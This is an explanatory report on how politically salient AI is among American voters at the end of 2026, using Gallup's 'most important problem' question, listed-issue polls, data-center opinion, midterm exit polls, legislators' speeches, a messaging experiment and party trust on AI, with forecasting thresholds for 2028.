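# When AI will become a major political issue, and what that means for policy agendas by 2028

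## What does it mean for AI to become politically salient?

The political salience of an issue is the weight that people give it compared with other issues. In the United States, artificial intelligence (AI) has little salience at the end of 2026, although most Americans have views about it, mostly worried ones. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, only about 1% gave an answer related to technology of any kind, as its *Most Important Problem* table shows.

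These figures can all be right, because the pollsters measured different things. People who disagree about whether AI is already a big political issue may be reading different polls. It is uncertain how far the gap between how much people worry about AI and how highly they rank it as an issue could close before the presidential election of 7 November 2028, and what governments would do differently if it did.

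Much of the interest in that question comes from the prospect of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. But voters could start to give AI higher priority because of electricity bills or children's chatbots, even if transformative AI isn't close. Transformative AI could also arrive while voters are still talking mostly about prices.

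### Opinion, strength and rank

A survey can measure what people think about an issue, how strongly they think it, and how they rank it against other issues. Quinnipiac's 73% measures opinion, and its split into 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned measures strength. Neither shows rank, because Quinnipiac did not ask respondents to compare the survival of humanity with other concerns, such as grocery prices.

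Political scientists make the same distinction with the words "importance" and "salience". *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, by Benoit and Laver, describes importance as usually absolute, since a person can call many issues very important at the same time, and salience as relative to other issues. The paper suggests picturing a politician with a fixed "saliency budget" of time and effort to divide among issues. Voters plausibly have something similar. AI's salience can therefore change when nobody has changed their mind about AI, because another issue got worse or went away.

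### The public, political and policy agendas

The public, political and policy agendas each need their own evidence. The public agenda is the set of issues that voters rank highest, which polls track. The political agenda is what politicians talk about, which researchers study through speeches, advertisements and party manifestos. Benoit and Laver describe one long-running method, which is to count the share of a manifesto's sentences that mention an issue. The policy agenda is what governments and legislatures act on, as shown by bills, laws, executive orders and hearings.

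The three agendas are connected. Legislators learn what the public cares about from letters, telephone calls and opinion polls, as *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) points out, and these help them decide where to spend legislative time. But the agendas change at different speeds. A senator can take up a new subject in an afternoon, perhaps hoping to become known for it before rivals do. A legislature takes longer because it needs a text, committee time and a majority. Voters mostly respond to their own experience and what they see in the news, and they have no duty to follow pending bills.

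So policy can run ahead of the public. In September 2009 just 1% of Americans in a CBS News/*New York Times* poll named the environment as the most important problem. The House of Representatives had passed a large climate bill that June. (The Senate never voted on it, so the example cuts both ways: low public rank did not keep the issue off the policy agenda, and being on the agenda did not produce a law.)

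### How the most important problem question works

In July 2026, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended, so people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. George Gallup developed it in the 1930s, and by 2011 Yeager and colleagues had counted more than 450 surveys since 1950 that used it. Because the wording has barely changed, the answers are the best long record of the American public agenda.

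Coders then sort the answers into several dozen categories. People may name more than one problem, so the categories add up to more than 100% (133% in September 2026). Gallup also publishes subtotals that count each person once. In July, 336 of the 1,200 respondents named at least one economic problem, giving 374 economic answers in total.

AI has no category of its own. The nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1% from March to September 2026 and fell below half a percent in several of those months. In a sample of this size, 1% is about twelve people, so changes between "1%" and "less than half a percent" are not meaningful.

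The table also counts some worries about AI under other categories. Suppose an insurance claims processor has watched her employer give half of her department's work to software agents. If she tells an interviewer that the most important problem is that "there won't be any jobs left," the coder will file her answer under "Unemployment/Jobs" because it doesn't mention AI. If she said that AI was taking the jobs, the coder could choose technology, unemployment, or both. If she complained that nobody in Washington was doing anything about it, the coder might choose "The government/Poor leadership", the largest category at 30%.

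Very little AI worry could be coded as unemployment for now. That category stood at 1% in September, so even if everyone in it had been thinking of AI, the combined figure would be only about 2%. The government category is big enough to include more AI worry, but most of the people in it presumably have other complaints. Coding therefore can't explain much of the present gap. It could matter a good deal in a recession with AI layoffs, when tens of millions of people might share Denise's fear and express it in her words.

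### Why lists give higher numbers

Pollsters can also read out a list of issues and ask people to choose among them or rate each one. These questions nearly always produce higher figures than open-ended ones. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center used both formats to ask which single issue had mattered most to people's vote. 58% chose the economy when it was one of five options, compared with 35% who named it when respondents had to come up with their own answer.

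Part of the reason is that a list reminds people of issues they care about but would not have thought of in the few seconds after an interviewer's question. Ratings raise the figures further, because a respondent can rate ten issues as extremely important without choosing among them. In an earlier campaign, *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* by KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported that 58% of Republican likely voters rated the federal deficit extremely important to their vote, which made it their second-highest issue. Only 12% named it when KFF asked for their top issue without a list.

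Gallup's own polling shows a similar split in 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published in October, reported that voters choosing from a list of issues gave the highest priority to the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. In September, 3% of adults had named healthcare in response to an open-ended question. The first question went to voters and the second to all adults, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Americans reliably say they care about healthcare when a pollster brings it up, but they seldom bring it up themselves. AI may be turning into the same kind of issue.

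### What the question leaves out

Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (working paper 2003, journal article 2005) that the open-ended question mixes up two things: how important an issue is to people, and how much of a problem it is at the moment. An issue is a problem to the extent that people are not getting what they want. If *I* is importance and *P* is the size of the problem, an issue's standing as an "important problem" is *I* × *P*, and a person asked for the most important problem names the issue with the highest product.

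In an invented example, Denise rates AI 8 out of 10 for importance but only 2 as a problem so far, and multiplying the two gives 16. She rates the cost of living 6 for importance and 7 as a problem, which gives 42, so she says "prices". If she then loses her job and AI rises from 2 to 6 as a problem, its product becomes 48 and she says "AI", although its importance to her is still 8. She would also say "AI" if prices settled down instead and the cost of living fell to 2 as a problem, because its product would drop to 12, below AI's original 16, even though nothing about AI had changed.

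Wlezien tested the idea on Gallup data for 1973 to 2000, using two measures of how bad things were: an index of leading economic indicators and the public's dislike of Russia. These accounted for about 73% of the variation in how many people named economic problems and a little under 60% of the variation in how many named foreign affairs. Changes in importance can explain at most the rest, some of which is survey error. The measures are crude and cover only 28 years, so the exact shares shouldn't be given much weight, but it is hard to dispute that more people name a problem when it gets worse.

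Asking about the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" doesn't fix this. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two questions get strikingly similar answers. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) also found signs that, in the 2005 British election, some people named what seemed to top the national agenda rather than what mattered most to them. If Americans answer the same way, a few weeks of heavy news coverage could lift AI in the polls before many voters care more about it.

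The words "this country today" may be the part of Gallup's question that suits AI least, because many fears about AI concern the whole world and the years ahead. Yeager and colleagues encountered the same problem with climate change. In September 2009 they randomly split a national panel of 906 adults into four groups and gave each group a different wording of the question. The table shows the share of each group whose first answer was the economy or the environment.

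| What the group had to name | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to prevent it | 10% | 25% |

A telephone survey that November gave much the same result, with the environment at 2% under the traditional wording and 21% under the last one. The effect is too large to be due to chance, and a pollster who used the last wording in 2026 would very likely get far more than 1% for AI. That number might not be a better guide to politics, because respondents can name the gravest long-run danger to the world without giving anything up, while candidates compete over what voters want now. Good Authority, a political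 science site, notes that researchers have no universally accepted method for measuring issue importance and that some doubt how well people's stated priorities predict their votes.

Gallup's traditional question is still the most useful measure of the public agenda, mainly because Gallup has decades of comparable readings for other issues. A rise in AI's share of answers would show that more people had AI at the front of their minds, but it would not by itself show that they cared more about it or would vote based on it.

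### Three thresholds and the calendar to 2028

"Major political issue" is too vague to forecast. Three thresholds make it more definite:

- 5% of Americans name AI in answers to an open-ended most important problem question.
- 10% name it in answers to such a question.
- AI ranks in the top five on a listed question.

Only five of Gallup's named categories reached 5% in September 2026: government and poor leadership (30%), the cost of living (13%), the economy in general (11%), immigration (10%) and war in the Middle East (7%). AI would have ranked sixth at 5%, and at 10% it would have tied with immigration, an issue politicians build whole campaigns around.

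The top-five threshold is a looser measure. It depends on whether the pollster lists AI and how many other issues are listed. AI could cross it while staying far below 5% in open-ended answers, as the case of healthcare suggests.

Sampling error also matters at these levels. Gallup's stated margin of four points applies to answers near 50%. For answers near 5%, the same survey design implies a margin of a little under two points, so one month at 5% is compatible with a true share of about 3% to 7%. Two or three months in a row at that level would be much better evidence. As long as Gallup has no separate category for AI, the technology category has to stand in for it. The Metaculus forecasting question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* already counts the two together.

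Little time remains before the 2028 election. If Gallup keeps to its monthly schedule, it will take 23 more readings from December 2026 through October 2028. Presidential candidates usually declare during the year before the election, so most will settle on their themes in 2027. Primary voters start choosing the parties' nominees in early 2028, and the general election is on 7 November. An issue that becomes prominent in the summer of 2028 could still sway that vote, but it would be too late to affect who is nominated. The members of Congress elected in November 2026 sit from January 2027 to January 2029, and the next president takes office only after that. Any federal AI law passed before the election therefore has to come from a Congress elected when about 1% of voters named technology as the country's main problem.

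## How much do voters care about AI at the end of 2026?

Between 1% and 4% of Americans choose AI when pollsters make them choose between issues, and about a third mark it when they can mark as many issues as they like. Nearly all the polls from the second half of 2026 fit that pattern. So do the exit polls from the midterm elections of 3 November, although some headlines suggested that voters cared more about AI than this.

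### AI in people's own words

The share of respondents who named technology in Gallup's monthly "most important problem" question has barely moved in a year. It was 1% in December 2025 and in April, August and September 2026, and less than half a percent in every other month from October 2025 to September 2026.

Two months in a row at 1% is the longest such run in that period, but each reading reflects only about a dozen people's answers, so the run is weak evidence of a rise.

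Gallup's question picks up real changes quickly, but mentions of AI have never jumped in a month the way mentions of war and immigration did in early 2026. War in the Middle East went from less than half a percent of answers in February to 5% in March and 8% in April, after the war with Iran began. Immigration rose from 10% in January to 20% in February and was back at 11% by April.

The 1% is also only a dozen people, too few to break down by age and party, so evidence about which voters care most has to come from other questions.

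*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to a question that ought to suit AI better. Between 6 and 12 July, Pew asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Someone who thinks politicians are neglecting AI has a good reason to name it here, even if it doesn't feel like a national problem yet. In the survey, 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration, 5% healthcare, 4% foreign policy and 4% Donald Trump. Pew published every answer that reached 4%, and AI was not among them, so its share was below 4%. This upper limit is less precise than Gallup's figure but consistent with it.

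There is less evidence from outside the United States. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. The economy came first, with a median of 23% across countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Politics was the most common answer in the United States and only eight other countries. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) mentions "technological disruption" as something governments face, but people most often raised the economy, work, governance and safety. Some of the answers about work may reflect fear of AI. Still, these results don't suggest that Americans are less likely than people elsewhere to name AI.

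### AI on a list

Listing AI as an option barely raises the share of people who choose it if they can pick only one issue. Echelon Insights, a polling firm, shows voters sixteen issues in random order and asks for the biggest one facing the country, then the second biggest. AI was the first choice of 1% in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 2% in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Adding second choices brings the totals to 3%, 4% and 4%. The July total tied AI with taxes for tenth place, behind the environment and climate change at 6%.

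The much higher figures come from questions that don't make people choose between issues. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October and asked which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the results and some from a Gallup survey of registered voters from 1 to 19 October. Gallup asked people to rate how important each issue would be to their vote for Congress. When Gallup used this format in 2018, the four answers ran from "extremely important" to "not that important". In 2026 one of the issues was the construction of data centers, which house the computers that run AI.

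| Poll | What people had to do | AI | Another issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Name the top problem in their own words | 1% (all technology) | Government and poor leadership, 30% |
| Puck, July | Choose the biggest of 16 issues | 2% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Puck, July | Choose the two biggest of 16 issues | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| Gallup, October, in EconoTimes | Rate each issue; share answering "extremely important" | 30% (data-center construction) | Iran, 47% |
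| AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes | Say which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |

In the AP-NORC poll, 35% of adults said that AI would matter to their vote, which is a large group for a campaign to try to win over. But this was easy to say, and in the same poll 84% said it about the cost of living, 69% about healthcare and 64% about the Iran war. The figures for five issues, including these four, add up to 337%, so the average respondent marked more than three of the five. Voters with that many priorities will presumably set some aside when two candidates disagree about grocery prices.

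When polls give people a list of issues, how close AI comes to the top five depends on the poll. It ranked fifth at best in the AP-NORC poll, where at least four issues placed above it, and tenth in Echelon's July poll.

### What people think of AI

Opinions about AI have changed more than its rank among voters' concerns. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on its research with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Only 9% thought it did more good than harm, and 52% thought the two were about equal. The share who thought it did more harm was 40% in 2023, so the public warmed to AI for two years and then cooled again.

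The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In the same age group, 41% had no trust at all in companies to use AI responsibly, up from 29% a year earlier.

Most people also expect AI to destroy jobs, but fewer worry about losing their own. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 29% of adults surveyed in February and March were worried they might lose work or hours to AI, and only 10% were very worried. Worry was most common among people aged 30 to 49, at 44%. Among all adults with jobs, about four in ten were worried. The gap between expecting national job losses and worrying about one's own job is one plausible reason so few people name AI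 as the country's top problem.

A large majority of Americans support regulating AI. In Quinnipiac's poll of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, 91% called guardrails on AI important, and 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed progress, as EconoTimes reported. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October found that most voters wanted new rules and thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The 86% figure is more informative than the 91% because those respondents accepted a tradeoff, but it doesn't show that any of them would change their vote to get the standards.

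The sharpest change of 2026 was in attitudes to data centers. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, which found 44% in favour of building them and 42% against. A year later, 72% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed an AI data center in their own community. The two polls can't measure the size of the shift, because they asked different questions and people tend to like things less when they are nearby.

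The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, then 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. It interviewed 1,241 people both times, so most of the change between the surveys comes from people changing their answers. The table compares opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area with the belief that AI will affect the country negatively over the next ten years.

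| Group | Oppose data centers, Feb–Mar | Oppose data centers, June–July | Expect a negative effect from AI, Feb–Mar | Expect a negative effect from AI, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 61% | 42% | 39% |
| Democrats | 57% | 69% | 45% | 41% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% | 38% | 36% |
| Ages 18–29 | 58% | 70% | 53% | 47% |
| Ages 30–49 | 52% | 60% | 47% | 42% |
| Ages 50–64 | 45% | 58% | 36% | 40% |
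| Ages 65 and over | 41% | 57% | 32% | 30% |

Opposition to data centers rose by 12 percentage points in four months, and strong opposition went from 31% to 44%. Expectations of AI itself changed by no more than sampling error could explain. People did not report hearing more about AI either, with 27% saying they had heard a great deal in the first survey and 23% in the second. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address."

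Polls about data centers are an imperfect measure of opinion on AI, because people can object to a data center over electricity bills, water or noise without having any particular view of AI. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes a 30-year-old Republican from Virginia who thinks data centers help the country compete but also worries about how much electricity they use. In the poll behind the story, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of that increase.

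Party makes little difference to what people expect from AI. In the summer Annenberg survey, Democrats were five points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative effect, which is within sampling error. The gap on regulation was wider, but majorities of both parties (80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans) thought the government had done too little. On data centers, Republicans moved at least as far as Democrats.

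Age matters more. Adults under 30 were 17 points more likely than those over 65 to expect a negative effect from AI. But young people vote at lower rates, especially in midterms, so the change among older people may matter more at the polls. Opposition to data centers rose by 16 points among over-65s, the largest rise of any age group.

Saad found that Democrats gave most issues greater importance than Republicans did in Gallup's October ratings, perhaps because their party was out of power. If Democrats rate AI or data centers as more important than Republicans do in such a poll, part of the gap may come from this general tendency.

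### September 2026 as a test

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, covered the resignation and the surge of public attention that followed. Many people heard the warning while nothing changed in most voters' daily lives, so this was a useful natural experiment in whether attention alone can move AI up the public agenda.

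Gallup's technology category stood at 1% in both August and September. This is a weak test, because Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month and may have done many of them before the news. A poll of this size could also easily miss a rise from 1% to 2%, though it would be very unlikely to miss a rise to 5%. AI was therefore probably well short of the lowest of the three thresholds during the interviews, but it could have risen later in the month.

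It is harder to tell whether people became more worried. Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about human survival at the end of September, and the Reuters/Ipsos results came out in early October. Both show a lot of concern after the event, but that isn't evidence that concern rose. The turn against data centers can't be a result of the resignation, because most of Annenberg's 12-point increase had happened by July.

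The October listed polls have the same limitation. AP-NORC's 35% would be much more informative next to a summer figure from an identically worded question. Echelon's question would be a good check because its readings before September were steady, at 3%, 4% and 4%. A reading of 8% or 10% for AI by November would be real evidence of an increase.

Even if AI's rank stayed flat through the autumn, that wouldn't mean people had ignored the warning, because they can find AI frightening and still rank other issues higher. Someone could read about Coxon, tell Quinnipiac that AI might threaten humanity, and still worry more about the rent. None of these polls shows that the resignation moved AI up the public agenda, but none cleanly compares opinion before and after it.

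### The midterm exit polls

The largest survey of voters in the 3 November elections was the AP Voter Poll, which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that NBC's exit polls also found voters most concerned with economics.

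Yet more than half of the voters in exit polls counted data centers as a top issue, according to Reason magazine's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building them in their own community.

Both sets of findings can be true, because voters can have more than one top issue. If about 70% of voters put the economy or democracy first, and more than 50% called data centers a top issue, at least a fifth must have done both. Similarly, roughly half of respondents in the AP poll called the cost of living crucial to their choice for Congress, and roughly half said the same of government corruption, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

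The exit-poll majority is still higher than Gallup's October survey would suggest, in which 30% rated data-center construction extremely important. The most likely reason is the wording, since calling something "a top issue" is a weaker claim than giving it the highest rating on a four-point scale. Late campaigning could also have contributed. Either way, data centers mattered much more to voters than senior congressional staff had expected. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, only 6% of them thought that AI or data centers would be among the three most important issues for midterm voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The staff were right that the cost of living would come first, but they may have underestimated how many people would also be angry about a data center.

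It is less clear that this anger decided many votes. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that, according to the advocacy group Climate Power, a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power has an interest in that result. NBC also found that voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration, so many voters who preferred them on data centers would have voted for them anyway.

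## Are politicians raising AI ahead of their voters?

Some politicians are raising AI ahead of their voters. By October 2026, Democrats who might run for president in 2028 were issuing more press releases about technology than about any other subject except jobs and the economy, while about 1% of Americans named technology as the country's main problem. Most legislators were talking about AI much less. In the spring, hardly any senior staff in Congress expected AI to matter to midterm voters.

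### Speeches in 33 parliaments

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) measured how often legislators talk about AI and what they say about its effects on work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Germany, India and Japan.

They first searched in each parliament's own language for a deliberately broad set of words related to AI and automation, which produced 19,411 speeches. They then ran these through Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, which classified 5,317 as connecting AI to jobs, wages, skills or conditions at work. For each of those, the model also recorded whether the speaker treated AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers did not give the model the speakers' party affiliations.

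To check the model, a researcher labelled 538 speeches by hand, and the model's labels matched 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. On another set of 190 speeches, many chosen for their difficulty, the model's labels matched a second researcher's 85.8% of the time. That is accurate enough for broad trends, but small differences between individual parties could still be noise.

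The speeches found in the first search rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of them that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore went from about 0.2% of the total to nearly 0.6%, a share that had roughly tripled but was still small.

Legislators in general therefore don't seem to be ahead of the public. A speech could count towards the 1.70% for a passing mention of automation, whereas Gallup counts only respondents who name technology as the country's biggest problem. Even by this looser measure, AI took up very little of what legislators said.

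Liberal parties talked about AI and work the most, and greens and the radical left the least, but the margins of error overlapped. The parties differed far more in what they said. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left called AI a threat to workers. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities in 80–86% of such speeches and threats in about a third (a speech could mention both). Social democrats mentioned the two about equally often.

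Radical-right parties mostly talked about AI as the mainstream right did. This is surprising because earlier research cited by Chueri and Törnberg found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to support these parties, so attacking AI would seem to suit them. If one of them changed its approach, AI could become a much more heated issue in its country.

Parties in government were also more positive about AI than parties in opposition, even after the researchers controlled for ideology and country. Not holding the White House may therefore have made it easier for American Democrats to criticise AI. Up to April 2026, speeches in the US House leaned strongly towards AI's opportunities for workers, but much of the American debate about data centers came later.

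### Presidential hopefuls and congressional staff

Politicians thinking about 2028 have probably moved fastest on AI. *Democrats audition the AI backlash for 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported an analysis by the research firm Upswing of 21 Democrats named as possible presidential candidates, including Gavin Newsom, Kamala Harris and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Upswing examined nearly 30,000 posts on X from 38 accounts and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who held office, all dated between 1 January and 15 October 2026. Over that period, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases.

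Upswing did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation and would like politicians to think the subject wins votes. Its involvement is a reason to check what Upswing counted, though not to dismiss the counts. Upswing counted mentions of technology as a whole. The most common topics were data centers and bans on phones in schools, and phone bans aren't about AI. The growth rates are also weak evidence of how common the mentions were on X, because mentions can quadruple from almost nothing. Without a matching count for Republicans, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was specific to Democrats.

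The ranking in press releases is more informative. These politicians ranked technology much higher than voters did in answers to Gallup, although AI may be only part of that category. Their positions were closer to voters' opinions, since large majorities already wanted AI regulation and opposed nearby data centers. A candidate can give an issue more priority than voters do while taking a position they already support, which is a fairly safe way to try out a new subject.

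Presidential hopefuls also risk less by raising AI than most members of Congress do. In a primary, they compete within their own party, often for activists and donors who follow politics closely. A House member in a close race has to decide whether a thirty-second ad about AI would help more than one about prices.

Senior congressional staff apparently didn't expect AI to be a top issue for midterm voters. In Punchbowl News's April survey, 6% of them put AI or data centers among the three issues that would matter most to those voters, including 7% of Democratic staff and 5% of Republican staff. The parties differed much more on healthcare, which 55% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans chose. Energy got 14%, and some of those staff may have been thinking of data centers' effect on electricity bills.

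These surveys are small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) covered 85 people, including chiefs of staff, legislative directors and press secretaries. If the April survey was about the same size, 6% was about five people. The result is still useful because people in these jobs help decide what members of Congress talk about, and very few of them saw AI as a midterm issue seven months before the vote.

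### An experiment with political messages

Politicians might hold back on AI if talking about it doesn't get voters to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this in a survey experiment with 11,418 people (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy). They ran the survey from 10 October to 4 November 2024 and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

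The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, along with policies to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue the survey.

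Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, gave their reasons, and chose policies they liked. They could also say they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements.

Even among people who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed these figures, in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

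| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The messages changed what people wanted from government, mostly in the expected direction. But none made people more willing to sign a petition, and two made them slightly less willing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization. This is accurate for the optimistic and balanced messages, but the pessimistic message, which is closest to what AI's critics say in campaigns, had no clear effect on mobilization.

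The statements also tended to make people's views more moderate. Optimists became more worried about jobs after reading the pessimistic statement, and pessimists became less worried after reading the optimistic one. Among people willing to sign a petition, the optimistic and balanced statements increased support for the balanced petition by 3.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. But the statements increased polarization among people over 65 and among those whose work is most exposed to AI.

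These results would give a politician reasons for caution. A party that wants to mobilise its supporters usually looks for an issue that makes them angrier the more they hear about it. Here, people who heard a political message either kept their views or moved towards a compromise. The messages were also a poor way to steer people towards one party's solutions, because all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar small amounts. Battiston and colleagues add that nobody yet knows who AI's long-term winners and losers will be, so parties don't know whom to appeal to.

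But the experiment can't show much about a real campaign. Respondents read one statement once, from a politician with no name or party, and no opponent replied. Voters in a campaign hear the same message for months from people they already like or dislike. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared. Repetition might make such effects last, or it might bore people, and a one-off experiment can't show which.

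Petitions are also a weak stand-in for votes. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but only around 3% did, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read. They did not ask people to rank AI against other issues, which would have measured salience directly.

The statements were also limited to jobs, with no mention of data centers, electricity bills, children's chatbots or human extinction. The fieldwork took place well before the 2026 backlash against data centers. The experiment is decent evidence that general talk about AI and jobs did not mobilize people in late 2024, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a 2028 advertisement that blames an opponent for a nearby data center.

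### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Political scientists say that a party "owns" an issue when voters trust it more than its rivals to handle that issue. Parties have an incentive to talk about the issues they own. Suppose a campaign persuades 100 undecided voters to choose a candidate on the basis of healthcare. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 55% of registered voters thought Democrats would do a better job on healthcare and 31% chose Republicans. If the 100 voters split in the same way, Democrats gain a net 24 votes. If the parties were two points apart, the same effort would gain the leading party two votes, and it would do better to spend its money on another subject. (Undecided voters are unlikely to split exactly as the whole electorate does, so this is only a rough guide.)

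An issue that neither party owns can therefore remain a minor political issue for a long time, even if most people are worried about it. Neither party advertises on it, so voters hear no clear contrast and have little reason to choose a candidate based on it, and journalists have less conflict to report. Voters then have no way to learn which party they prefer on the issue, which keeps ownership unclear. Chueri and Törnberg cite earlier research on digitalization, which found that parties often avoided technological issues for this reason.

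Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in 2025. In *Party Handling of Issues*, a table of YouGov results from that year, 20% of American adults preferred Republicans on AI and 18% preferred Democrats. Most people picked neither, with 30% saying the parties were about the same and 33% unsure. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March 2026, voters still trusted neither party to handle AI adequately, according to The Washington Times (2026).

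Polls in September 2026 seemed to disagree about which party voters trusted more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a *New York Times*/Siena poll, published on 15 September, in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more. Mills and Curi reported that likely voters trusted Democrats more in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. A Quinnipiac poll released on 29 September also had Democrats ahead.

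| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Did not choose a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2025 | 18% | 20% | 63% |
| *New York Times*/Siena, September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% |

The conflict is smaller than the headlines suggest. The Republican edge in the *Times*/Siena poll was within the margin of error, so the disagreement is best read as one between a tie and a Democratic lead.

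Sampling error is still unlikely to explain the gap between Quinnipiac's 13-point lead and a tie. The difference also seems specific to AI, rather than the result of a Quinnipiac sample that was friendlier to Democrats. On the economy, Democrats led by seven points in the *Times*/Siena poll and six in Quinnipiac's, and on immigration they did better in the *Times*/Siena poll.

The Democratic share was almost the same in both polls, at 40% and 42%, but the Republican share was 13 points lower in Quinnipiac's poll and the share who chose neither party was 11 points higher. This is most likely because many Republican-leaning voters have no firm view of which party is better on AI. They might name their own party if a pollster seems to want an answer, and decline to choose if "no difference" feels acceptable. In Quinnipiac's poll, 13% volunteered that there was no difference and 16% had no opinion.

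Timing could also have contributed to the gap. Jacob Coxon's warning about human extinction had just reached the news when the *Times*/Siena results came out, and Donald Trump was attacking AI "doomers" that week. Some Republicans who were worried about AI may have lost confidence in their party over the rest of the month. Because the polls came from different firms and used different questions, we can't tell how much of the gap came from timing.

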